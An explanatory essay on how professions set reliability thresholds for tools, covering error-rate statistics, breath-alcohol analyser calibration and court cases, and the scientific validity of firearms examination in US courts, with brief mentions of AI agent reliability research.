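# How professions decide when a tool is reliable enough to rely on

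## What it means to rely on a tool, and how its errors are measured

Medicine, engineering, forensic science and law all depend on tools that their practitioners did not build and whose workings they often could not explain, such as laboratory tests, measuring instruments, methods of comparison and computer programs, lately including AI. For each new tool, the profession has to decide when its members may act on the output. Checking every output by other means would be safe but would defeat the tool's purpose. Skipping the check saves time but exposes someone, often a patient, a defendant or a passenger, to the tool's errors.

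In a survey of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying answers (cited in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

Relying on a tool, in the sense used here, means acting on its output without independently checking that output. Suppose a city inspector tests drinking water for lead, which the law limits to 10 micrograms per litre. The laboratory measures lead well but takes a week. Her new handheld meter displays a number within a minute and sounds an alarm above 10. She relies on the meter if she tells a family that their water is safe because the alarm did not sound. If she also sends every sample to the laboratory, she uses the meter without relying on it and gains little from it. The reliability threshold is the level of performance that someone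 must demonstrate before a profession permits reliance on a tool.

### The basic measures

Repeatability is the easiest property to test. The inspector measures one glass of water five times in ten minutes and gets 13.0, 13.1, 12.9, 13.0 and 13.0. In its international vocabulary of measurement, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) limits the term to agreement among measurements made within a short time with the same procedure, operator, instrument and place. If a colleague with another meter in another town also gets about 13, the committee calls that agreement reproducibility.

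Neither property shows that 13 is right. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, so if the glass holds 10 micrograms per litre, the meter is repeatable but inaccurate. The inspector can discover this by calibrating the meter. She measures solutions of known strength, say 5, 10 and 20, and gets 8, 13 and 23. She records that the meter reads 3 too high and subtracts 3 from later readings. The JCGM definition of calibration covers both steps: finding how readings relate to known standards, then using that relation to turn later readings into results. Calibration is distinct from adjustment, which would change the meter itself. To rely on the stated strengths of her solutions, the inspector also needs traceability, a documented chain of calibrations back to a national or international standard.

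Validity means that the meter detects lead itself rather than something that often accompanies it. If the sensor also reacts to copper, a house with copper pipes and no lead may set off the alarm every time, and calibrating the meter in pure lead solutions will not reveal the fault.

The FBI once used a method with this kind of weakness. Starting in the 1960s, its laboratory compared the chemical make-up of crime-scene bullets and unused bullets to show that they came from the same box. In 2004 the National Research Council reviewed the method and found that examiners could measure the elements in a bullet reliably. But a single batch of indistinguishable lead could yield anywhere from about 12,000 to more than 35 million bullets, so a match was weak evidence that two bullets came from the same box. The FBI stopped using the method in 2005. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and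 Technology (PCAST) described the case in its 2016 report on forensic science.

The meter's alarm gives a yes or a no, so its errors need separate measures. The inspector takes 400 samples the laboratory has already analysed, 200 above the legal limit and 200 below, and runs the corrected meter on them without knowing which are which. The alarm sounds for 190 of the 200 contaminated samples, so its sensitivity is 95%. It also sounds for 10 of the 200 clean samples, a false positive rate of 5%. Its specificity, the share of clean samples it correctly passes, is 95%.

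These figures depend partly on the choice to set the alarm at 10. An alarm at 8 would catch more contaminated water but also wrongly flag more clean water. An error rate also depends on which results are counted in the denominator. PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that examiners try 1,000 times, with 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers. Its false positive rate is 1% among all examinations but 100% among conclusive ones. PCAST wants juries to hear the rate among conclusive results, since those are what prosecutors normally use against a defendant.

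Repeatability deserves more attention in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, because the same instruction can lead to different actions on successive runs. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share *p* of successful runs, and compute (2*p* − 1)². The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, which is appropriate because consistency is separate from accuracy. Their February 2026 results, covering 15 models and two sets of tasks, showed that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their "reliability" combines consistency, robustness when conditions change, and the match between an agent's confidence and its success. They call part of this match "calibration", in a sense common in machine learning, meaning that an agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed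 80% of the time.

### Why a good test can give mostly false alarms

The inspector now takes her meter, with its 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, to a city of 10,000 taps, of which 1% are contaminated. The meter detects 95 of the 100 contaminated taps and misses 5. It also gives a false alarm for 5% of the 9,900 clean taps, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so the chance that any given alarm means contaminated water is about 16%.

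Nothing is wrong with the meter. Clean taps outnumber contaminated ones by 99 to 1, so a small fraction of the clean ones swamps nearly all of the others. The appendix to the PCAST report gives the general formula. Divide the sensitivity by the false positive rate to get the Bayes factor, here 0.95/0.05 = 19. Take the odds against contamination before the test, here 99. The chance that a positive result is correct is

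Bayes factor / (Bayes factor + prior odds against) = 19 / (19 + 99) ≈ 16%.

In a town where half the taps are contaminated, the prior odds are 1 and 95% of the same meter's alarms are correct. To match that in the first city, the meter would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,000.

PCAST holds that a forensic method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps considerably lower, depending on the application. A database search, for example, can require a much lower rate. If a match came from searching 100,000 samples, some statisticians would set the prior odds at 100,000 to 1 against it being correct. With 95% sensitivity and one false positive per 1,000 comparisons, such a match would be correct less than 1% of the time. In court, however, nobody can work out the prior odds by counting. People hold very different beliefs about them, and some commentators would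 rather give jurors the measured error rates and let them weigh those rates against the other evidence.

The meter is far more reliable when it stays silent than when it sounds an alarm. It stays silent at 9,410 taps, and only 5 of those are contaminated, roughly 1 in 1,900. The inspector could therefore reasonably rely on silence and send a sample to the laboratory only when the alarm sounds, so the laboratory would analyse 590 samples instead of 10,000. Nobody would check the 5 contaminated taps that the meter missed, and deciding whether that number is acceptable takes more than statistics.

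### What a clean record proves

A tool with no known failures may still have a failure rate above zero. Suppose a newer meter has gone through 100 trials without a mistake. If it failed 1% of the time, it would still pass all 100 trials in more than a third of such tests, but at a 10% failure rate it would do so in only about 1 in 38,000.

The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, usually at 95% confidence. Let *p* be the chance of failure on each trial. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the exact result in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. Taking natural logarithms gives a shortcut. The logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so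 *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. PCAST considers it misleading to tell a jury in that situation that the error rate is zero. The shortcut works well only above about 30 trials. After 10 clean trials, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. PCAST lists four accepted methods, which give bounds from 1.9% to 3.2% for 100 clean trials.

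When failures do occur, the calculation has to include the chance of seeing that many or fewer. For one failure, the equation becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05. The approximate solutions are these:

| Failures in *n* trials | 95% upper bound | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 475 | 4,750 |
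| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |

A rate below one in a billion would take three billion clean trials, a difficulty that makers of aircraft software know well.

A tester who plans 300 trials and sees one failure may extend the test to 475 trials and, if no other failure occurs, still claim an error rate below 1%. But a tool that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass the extended test about 7.5% of the time, though the stated confidence level allows only 5%. PCAST requires researchers to fix a study's design in advance, which guards against this problem.

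Drug researchers use the rule of three when they plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* set its sample size at 1,250 patients given the painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group.

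The 3/*n* bound is an upper limit, and it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours using 3/*n* as the frequency of side effects that emerge only after a drug goes on sale, which can make some of them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a broader objection that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations, and that it is better to use all the available information and carry the full range of uncertainty into those calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If a procedure has five steps, each with 100 error-free trials, adding the 3% bounds gives 15%, though it would be remarkable if all five error rates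 were at their upper limits.

This arithmetic assumes independent trials, test cases like those met in use, and an unchanged tool. Three hundred samples from one street with the same pipes are closer to one trial than to 300. Results on clear, complete fingerprints don't establish the error rate for smudged fragments from crime scenes, so PCAST insists on test material of the quality found in real cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings of AI agents and decisions to deploy them shift with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge grading the results. If the manufacturer replaces the meter's sensor, the old trials no longer count towards *n* unless someone can show that the change makes no difference.

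Failures can also be counted only if somebody notices them. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one per 11 million cases, on the grounds that the bureau knew of only one mistake among 11 million identifications. As PCAST observes, he had assumed that every mistake came to light. Examiners doing casework have no independent record of the correct answers, so only tests with known answers can yield an error rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends similar suspicion of reports that a drug caused no harm, and recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

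### Four questions to put to every case

Error rates describe how well a tool performs. Whether people are permitted to rely on it also depends on human decisions, which a reader can identify in any profession by asking four questions.

1. What is the tool for? Its intended use consists of the task, the users and the conditions for which someone tested and approved it. Trials by trained inspectors on cold tap water reveal little about how the meter performs on well water in a householder's hands.

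2. How wrong may it be, and who chose that number? In an addendum to its report, PCAST wrote that the acceptable error rate depends on context, and even the customary 95% confidence is a convention. Severity counts along with frequency. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. It also matters whether the person who picked the number will bear any of the errors.

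3. Who checks its output? A false positive rate of 5% is tolerable if a laboratory tests every alarm, and may be intolerable if nobody does. The check has to be a real one. People tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias, and they defer to colleagues too. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a fingerprint to a man in Oregon. A second examiner, who knew of the first one's conclusion, confirmed it, and the FBI held the man for two weeks.

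4. What happens when it changes? Sensors age, manufacturers update software, and a city may switch to a different water source while the meter stays exactly as it was. Someone has to decide which changes call for new tests, and who pays for them.

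## Breath-alcohol analysers and the rules of calibration

Calibrating an instrument shows how it reads that day, but parts wear out and technicians make mistakes, so a profession that relies on an instrument for years has to keep checking it. Breath-alcohol analysers are the desktop machines police use to test suspected drunk drivers. They are well documented because their readings often decide the case and defence lawyers have challenged almost every step behind them. In most US states, driving with an alcohol level of 0.08 or more is an offence in itself, so a court can convict on the reading alone, although nobody can retest the breath.

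The limit of 0.08 means 0.08 grams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. The analyser measures alcohol in breath, and 2,100 millilitres of breath is assumed to hold as much alcohol as one millilitre of blood. On that assumption, 210 litres of breath holds as much alcohol as 100 millilitres of blood, so laboratories report results in grams per 210 litres of breath.

### How calibration works over an instrument's life

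For a breath analyser, the known sample can be a dry gas from a pressurised cylinder, or a solution of alcohol in water, heated to 34°C so that the vapour above it resembles human breath.

The tolerance is the largest difference allowed between the reading and the known value. The North Dakota Attorney General's *Intoxilyzer 8000 Annual Inspection* form (2026) sets it at 0.005 either way for a weak sample and 5% either way for a strong one. The two limits are equal at a concentration of 0.100. Below that, a percentage limit would soon become too small to be workable, because 5% of 0.020 is 0.001, the smallest step that a reading with three decimal places can show.

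A careful technician tests the analyser before doing any work on it and again after any adjustment. The first results, called as-found readings, show whether the analyser was still accurate at the end of its time in service, and so whether the tests since the last calibration can be trusted. The later results, called as-left readings, show how accurate it is when it goes back into service. A technician who adjusts the analyser before testing it loses the evidence about the earlier tests. The interval between calibrations limits how many tests a bad as-found result can put in doubt, so with checks every six months, at most six months of tests are affected.

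The known sample and every thermometer or barometer involved have their own errors. Measurement uncertainty is an estimate of how far these combined errors may put a result from the true value. Traceability makes the estimate possible because each link in the chain back to the national standard has a stated uncertainty. In the United States, the chain ends at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

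### One Alaska report, line by line

The Alaska Scientific Crime Detection Laboratory's *Breath Alcohol Calibration Report* (2026) covers one analyser, a DataMaster DMT with serial number 100392. The laboratory received it on 16 December 2025 with no apparent damage. The report lists the procedure manual and a calibration range of 0.020 to 0.300 grams per 210 litres, so a reading of 0.350 would fall outside what the laboratory had tested.

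The analyst took the as-found readings on the day the instrument arrived, measuring three gases several times each. The as-left readings date from 18 and 19 February 2026 and cover six gases, each measured five times.

| Gas (nominal value) | As found: target | As found: mean | As left: target | As left: mean | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | ±0.002 |
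| 0.040 | – | – | 0.040 | 0.040 | ±0.003 |
| 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.080 | ±0.004 |
| 0.100 | – | – | 0.100 | 0.099 | ±0.004 |
| 0.150 | – | – | 0.150 | 0.148 | ±0.006 |
| 0.300 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.299 | 0.299 | ±0.012 |

The 0.300 gas had a target of 0.293 in December because a gas is thinner when the air pressure is lower. The pressure that day was 29.22 inches of mercury, compared with the standard 29.92, and 0.300 × 29.22/29.92 = 0.293. An error in the barometer would cause an error in the target, so the report includes the barometer's serial number.

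The as-found means were all within 0.001 of their targets, so this check gave no reason to doubt the tests the analyser had run before December. But an internal check had gone out of range, and the analyst wrote, "VOC internal standard greater than 3%. Adjustment needed."

After the adjustment, the largest gap between mean and target was 0.002, at the 0.150 target. The certificate includes no tolerance, so a reader cannot tell how large a gap the laboratory would have accepted. North Dakota's 5% tolerance would have allowed a gap of 0.0075 at that target.

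The laboratory gives its uncertainties with a "coverage factor" of 2, which means it doubled the estimated standard deviation of the calibration error, a measure of the error's typical size, to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. At 0.080 the range is 0.076 to 0.084. The laboratory notes that this uncertainty covers only the calibration process, not breath samples from drivers. People differ in how deeply they exhale and in how their breath alcohol relates to their blood alcohol, so a suspect's roadside result is more uncertain than any value in the table.

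According to the remaining lines, the gases are traceable to NIST and come from an accredited supplier, and an accredited company calibrates the external barometers. One person authorised the results and another reviewed them, both on 10 March 2026.

### New Jersey accepts an analyser on conditions

New Jersey's older breath-testing machines could no longer be repaired because nobody made the parts, so the state chose the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger, to replace them. Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged it. A retired judge, acting as special master for the New Jersey Supreme Court, heard four months of testimony on the device. The court then sent the case back to him so that the defendants' experts could examine the source code. After this unusually thorough examination, the court accepted the Alcotest in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008).

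One dispute was about the 2,100-to-1 ratio, which does not fit everyone. The court kept it because the evidence showed that it underestimates blood alcohol in the great majority of people. Another was about the fuel cell, one of the Alcotest's two sensors (the other uses infrared light). A fuel cell starts to age as soon as it enters service and eventually reads too low, so the software adjusts its results upwards. The defendants said this inflated their readings. The court allowed the correction but cut the calibration interval from a year to six months, which gave technicians more chances to find and replace ageing cells.

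The court also chose a tolerance itself. The Alcotest compares several measurements of a driver's breath and accepts them only if they agree closely enough, but its software allowed twice the spread that the court considered sound. The court ordered Draeger's software changed to a margin of 0.005 or 5% either side of the mean. The same numbers appear on North Dakota's form, but there they are used to compare the analyser with a known sample rather than to test repeatability. Earlier Alcotest results that failed the stricter margin could no longer prove that a driver was over the limit.

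The experts found an error in the source code that could produce a wrong final figure when a driver gave a third breath sample. The printout still showed the individual measurements correctly, so the court told the state to recompute the final figure from them with a formula and to fix the program. It also required the state to restore a function that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. It declined to require a breath temperature sensor or a particular programming standard.

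The court accepted one model running version 3.11 of its software and set other conditions for its later use. Only the manufacturer, Draeger, may alter the software, every printout must show the software version, and the state must give public notice of revisions. Draeger must also offer training to defence lawyers and their experts. In every case, prosecutors must hand over twelve documents about the instrument and put the most important into evidence, including the latest calibration report and the credentials of the person who did the calibration.

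### The missing thermometer

Ten years later, one of those papers came into doubt. New Jersey calibrated its Alcotests with heated alcohol solutions, whose temperature matters because a warmer solution gives off more alcohol. If the solution is too cool, its vapour contains less alcohol than the label indicates, and an analyser calibrated to it will read too high from then on. The state's procedure therefore required the coordinator to check each solution with a NIST-traceable thermometer and to stop unless it showed 34 ± 0.2°C.

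In 2016 a grand jury indicted Marc Dennis, a New Jersey State Police coordinator who calibrated analysers in five counties. The state alleged that he had calibrated three instruments without using the thermometer, then falsely certified that he had used it. Prosecutors counted 20,667 people who had given breath samples on machines he had calibrated. Eileen Cassidy, one of them, had pleaded guilty solely because of her Alcotest result, and she asked to withdraw the plea. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court used her case to decide whether results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were admissible.

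Andreas Stolz, the defence's expert, estimated that an undetected error of one degree would shift readings by 7%. A driver with a true level of 0.075 would then get a reading of about 0.080, just enough for a conviction. (The court's example gives a reading of 0.082, a shift of more than 7%.) At the same rate, the permitted error of 0.2 degrees would move a reading of 0.080 by only about 0.001.

Nobody showed that the temperature of any solution had been off by a degree. The state argued that the thermometer was a redundant safeguard, since two other probes measured the temperature during calibration, no other state with Alcotests required a third, and ten things would have to go wrong at once for an error to go undetected. The special master, another retired judge, found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. He thought these would rarely coincide, but that with roughly 1,200 calibrations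 a year, some miscalibrations could plausibly go undetected. He gave little weight to other states' practice because each had a heavily customised version of the machine.

Draeger had made and calibrated both of the other probes. Thomas Brettell, who designed the procedure as head of the state's forensic laboratories, had added the thermometer because any bias in Draeger's laboratory could affect every Draeger part, and the parts would then agree with one another while all being wrong. Testifying for the state, Brettell said he thought the other probes were good enough to preserve reliability, but he conceded under questioning that without the thermometer there was some uncertainty that nobody could quantify.

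The court excluded the results on that ground. Stolz explained that every measurement has some uncertainty, which scientists can accept as long as they know its size. The Draeger probes lacked an unbroken chain of calibrations to NIST, so the size of their uncertainty was unknown. The state also had to show that scientists generally accept results produced in this way (New Jersey still used that test in criminal cases, rather than the federal *Daubert* standard). A defendant did not have to prove that her own reading was wrong, which would have been nearly impossible without an independent record of the solution's temperature on the day.

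The court threw out Cassidy's conviction, though she had died by then, and ordered the state to notify everyone affected. It also recommended that coordinators record the thermometer readings in future.

A special adjudicator found that New Jersey had failed to identify and notify everyone it should have. The finding came in the case of Thomas Zingis, who was convicted of drunk driving in 2018 and faced a heavier sentence because of a 2012 conviction. Prosecutors argued that the 2012 result was sound because his county was not on the list and he had never received a notice. In *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a ruling that had removed the heavier sentence. Prosecutors must now check any earlier conviction from between November 2008 and April 2016 before a court counts it. They look up the old summons in a spreadsheet of 236,664 test records, find the analyser's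 serial number and compare it with a list of the coordinator's calibrations. Good records make it possible to trace a faulty calibration to everyone it affected, but New Jersey was still assembling them six years after *Cassidy*.

### Minnesota and Jacksonville

Minnesota has about 220 DataMaster DMT analysers. Each contains a cylinder of gas, which it measures during every breath test as a control. When officers changed a cylinder, they typed its alcohol concentration into the machine. In September 2025 the state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension learned that some officers had typed the wrong value, so those machines had been comparing their control readings with the wrong target. Chuck Ramsay, a defence lawyer, had found the problem while working on two cases, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *BCA stands behind disputed DWI tests as ‘accurate and reliable’* (2025).

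On 10 October the bureau suspended every DataMaster in the state until local agencies had verified the entries, as it announced in *BCA orders immediate statewide inspection of DWI testing instruments* (2025). It also took the job of changing cylinders away from the police. By 6 November, the bureau's *DataMaster updates* (2025) had reported 455 possibly affected cases in nine places. In Blue Earth County, an employee had made the wrong entries in October 2024, and the county had to review 161 tests run over the next six and a half months, according to Radio Mankato's *Blue Earth County Investigating DataMaster Issue Regarding Impairment Tests* (2025). The machine had run a control during each of these tests.

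Three weeks after the suspension, the bureau announced that the tests were accurate. Its scientists had repeated the control calculations with the correct concentrations and found the results within the permitted margins, according to *BCA verifies results of DWI tests in question, finds they are accurate* (2025). Ramsay replied that the bureau had released no data for review. He said prosecutors or courts had already dropped several cases by then and would not revive them.

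The Jacksonville sheriff's office had replaced rubber rings, which cost about a dollar each, inside its Intoxilyzer 8000 analysers without keeping records (Action News Jax, *$1 rubber ring in breathalyzer could put thousands of Florida DUI cases in jeopardy*, 2026). The office regarded the work as maintenance, but on 12 August 2026 a panel of three judges ruled that it was unauthorised repair and suppressed the breath test of Sergio Rosario Cruz Lopez, a driver arrested in 2025. Prosecutors then began reviewing about 950 pending cases, though some may go ahead on other evidence, such as video (Jacksonville Today, *Hundreds of DUI cases under review after Breathalyzer ruling in Jacksonville*, 2026).

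Cruz Lopez's lawyer, David Robbins, makes the more serious allegation that the state's inspectors recalibrated faulty analysers and passed them without telling anyone about the faults. If he is right, the people who needed the as-found readings to identify which drivers got bad results never received them.

### Do small errors change verdicts?

Prosecutors can reasonably object that in these rulings New Jersey discarded thousands of results to protect a small number of drivers near the limit, if there were any. If an Alcotest read 7% too high, a driver who got 0.150 had a true level of about 0.140, still far above the limit. Only readings from 0.080 to about 0.085 could belong to drivers who were actually below it. The 2,100-to-1 ratio already favours most drivers, and the Alcotest cuts off extra digits instead of rounding up.

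The calculation assumes, however, that the error was no more than 7%, which is the figure for a temperature that is off by one degree. Without a trustworthy temperature measurement, nobody could say how many degrees off it might have been. In *Cassidy*, the court answered that a reading's reliability depends on the documented procedure behind it, and that the state cannot omit a required step and then ask judges to assume that the step would have found nothing wrong. The state would then be relying on the accuracy that the step was there to establish.

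That answer is strongest where the lost information cannot be recovered, as in New Jersey, where there were no thermometer readings to recalculate from. The programming error in *Chun*, by contrast, left the underlying measurements intact, so a formula could repair the results. Minnesota's bureau had the control readings and could find out what each cylinder contained, so recalculation was sensible there too, provided that the bureau let outsiders check the work. Jacksonville is harder to classify, because the judges objected to an unrecorded repair, but the new rubber ring may have made no difference to the readings or may even have improved them. Complete records also prove little by themselves. Minnesota's machines had a control result on file for every test, and for months nobody noticed that the target was wrong.

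Courts also disagree about which departures from procedure matter. In the mid-2000s, Minnesota defence lawyers challenged an older analyser in a dispute affecting about 4,000 drivers. A judge found errors in its source code but ruled that they did not impair its accuracy, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Faulty breath test may have compromised DWI charges*. In *Derek Alexander Knapp vs. Commissioner of Public Safety* (2025), the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that the state meets its initial burden by showing that a certified operator ran the test and that the machine passed its diagnostic checks. Knapp's objection concerned the 15 minutes during which officers must watch a suspect before the test. The state's supreme court heard his appeal in January 2026, according to its *En Banc Calendar* (2026). Its ruling that November will change how courts decide whether to admit breath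 tests, as Keller reported in *Minnesota Supreme Court clarifies rules on breathalyzer test results* (2026), so the lower court's approach may no longer hold. The same month, Florida judges excluded radar readings from two speeding cases because of poor documentation, according to WFTV's *Judge excludes radar evidence in two Florida ‘super speeder’ cases* (2026).

Acceptance of an analyser was not permanent in any of these places. It depended on the software version, the calibration date and the conduct of whoever had last opened the machine, and it could lapse even while the machine was working perfectly. Two identical Alcotests in New Jersey could give the same reading on the same night, and a court could admit one reading and exclude the other because of who had calibrated the machine.

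## Matching bullets to guns: how courts test an expert method

Firearms examiners judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet found at a crime scene. A court that doubts a breath analyser can demand its calibration report, but there is no such report for an examiner, who makes the comparison mentally. Examiners have matched bullets to guns for about a century, and for most of that time American courts accepted their conclusions without knowing how often they were wrong.

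### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The oldest US test for scientific testimony comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector that relied on blood pressure. The judges required a scientific method to have gained general acceptance in its field, and they found that physiologists and psychologists did not yet accept this one. The outcome of such a test depends heavily on which profession's acceptance counts. PCAST pointed out that the *Frye* judges did not look to lie-detector experts. It argued that the scientists who judge bullet matching should likewise include statisticians and measurement specialists as well as the examiners who practise it.

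The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug. Trial judges now had to assess a method's scientific validity themselves. The Court gave them five factors to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
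- whether standards control how people use it
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Court extended the judge's duty to cover technical and experience-based testimony. By 2016 more than half the states had rules like the federal ones, and the others kept *Frye* or some version of it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has also stated that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions, a standard that lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. The drafters added this because many judges had been leaving weaknesses in an expert's methods for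 the jury to weigh. (A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same conditions to AI output that a party offers without an expert.)

None of these tests sets a numerical limit on the error rate. "More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, so a method that is right 51% of the time does not automatically pass. Two judges can read the same study, agree that the error rate is 2%, and rule differently without either misapplying the law.

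### What a firearms examiner does

Manufacturers cut spiral grooves into a gun barrel to make the bullet spin. Cutting and later wear leave small imperfections in the metal, which scratch each bullet that passes through. The firing pin and other parts mark the cartridge case, the metal shell that held the bullet and powder.

An examiner starts with class characteristics, which are features of the gun's design, such as the size, shape and orientation of its parts. If these differ, the examiner reports an elimination, meaning that this gun did not fire the bullet. If they agree, the examiner puts a test bullet from the gun beside the crime-scene bullet under a comparison microscope and checks whether the finer, accidental marks agree. The examiner then reports an identification, an elimination or "inconclusive". Guns from the same production run can share fine marks, called subclass characteristics,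 which are easy to mistake for the marks of a single gun.

The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) permits an identification when there is "sufficient agreement" between the marks. It defines this as so much agreement that it is practically impossible for another tool to have made the mark. PCAST objected that the definition was circular. The FBI Laboratory replied that "practical impossibility" is the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement. AFTE acknowledges that the judgment is subjective and depends on training and experience.

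Courts had understandable reasons to treat experience as proof. Under *Frye*, judges could look to the profession's view of a method, and firearms examiners naturally accepted their own. The examiners also had training, a professional association and a journal. Rule 702 lists experience among an expert's possible qualifications, and a committee note from 2000 adds that in some fields reliable testimony rests mostly or entirely on it. Jurors could also look at a photograph and see the scratches line up.

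But experience improves people's judgment only if they find out when they are wrong. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a firearms examiner could repeat one mistake for thirty years without noticing. Jurors learn little from seeing the scratches line up unless they know how often bullets from different guns look just as similar. PCAST quotes John Potter, a judge in an early DNA case, who wrote that without such figures jurors cannot tell whether a shared pattern is as ordinary as a portrait having two eyes or "as unique as the Mona Lisa".

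### PCAST's demand for black-box studies

PCAST's 2016 report distinguished two kinds of validity. Foundational validity means that a method can, in principle, produce reliable results, and PCAST intended the term to match "reliable principles and methods" in Rule 702. Validity as applied means that the examiner used the method reliably in the case before the court. PCAST wanted examiners to show this by taking rigorous proficiency tests and disclosing both the results and whether they had known anything about the case that might have influenced them. Existing tests may not have been very demanding. The president of the leading US supplier of these tests had said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

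For methods that depend on human judgment, PCAST held that only black-box studies can establish foundational validity. In these studies, researchers give many examiners bullets or cartridge cases whose source the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. PCAST wanted the studies to use realistic samples and a design fixed in advance, and to give examiners no way to learn the answers. It also wanted people with no stake in the result to run or oversee each study, other scientists to have access to the data, and separate groups to reach similar results.

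Firearms examiners already had studies showing almost no errors. In 2009 the head of the FBI's firearms unit wrote that a qualified examiner would rarely if ever make a false identification. PCAST found that many of these studies were too easy. In four of them, examiners matched a set of bullets or cartridge cases to a set of guns, and the right gun was always in the set. An examiner could score perfectly by picking the closest match, whereas in a real case the closest match may be the wrong gun. Each answer also narrowed down the rest, since if bullets A and B came from the same gun, bullet C must match both or neither. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a US military laboratory, compared the exercise to a Sudoku puzzle.

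His centre helped to pay for a study without such hints. The Ames Laboratory, a national laboratory in Iowa independent of law enforcement, collected cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols and gave each of 218 examiners 15 separate problems. Each problem consisted of one questioned case and three cases from a known gun. The known gun had fired the questioned case in five problems and had not in the other ten, but the examiners did not know these numbers. The laboratory reported its results in 2014.

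PCAST compared them with the earlier results. The rates here leave out inconclusive answers.

| Design | Correct | Inconclusive | False positives | False positive rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right gun always present (four studies) | 10,205 | 23 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Right gun sometimes missing (Miami-Dade) | 188 | 138 | 4 | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Separate problems (Ames) | 1,421 | 735 | 22 | 1.5% | 2.2% |

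When the gun that fired the bullet might not be among those being compared, the false positive rate rose roughly 80- to 100-fold, and more than a third of the answers were inconclusive.

The Ames rate of 1.5%, or 1 error in 66, is an average over examiners with very different error rates. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Each examiner had ten different-gun problems, and those five were wrong on about 40% of them, while the other 213 were wrong about once in 1,000. The average fits almost no examiner, which is a good reason for a jury to want the test results of the one who is testifying.

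PCAST concluded that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity because it had only one properly designed study. Fingerprint analysis met the standard in the same report because it had two, although its false positive rate could have been as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to the other. The upper bound for firearms was between those figures, at 1 in 46. The verdicts therefore differed because researchers had repeated only the fingerprint test, not because of the size of the error rates.

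PCAST then left it to the courts to decide whether to admit firearms evidence anyway. A 2016 legal commentary, *PCAST on "Foundational Validity," Evidentiary Reliability, and the Admissibility of "Firearms Analysis"*, found this puzzling, because if foundational validity corresponds to a condition of Rule 702, a method that lacks it would seem to fail the rule. In its 2017 addendum, PCAST asked judges more openly whether one good study, together with several imperfect ones, was legally sufficient.

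### The later studies

The FBI and the Ames Laboratory later ran a larger study. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (2023), 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases from three types of firearm. The false positive rate was 0.656% for bullets, about 1 in 150, and 0.933% for cartridge cases, about 1 in 107. A small number of examiners again made most of the errors. This looks like the second study PCAST had asked for, though a strict reader could object that the Ames Laboratory took part in both studies and that the FBI, which employs firearms examiners, has a stake in the result.

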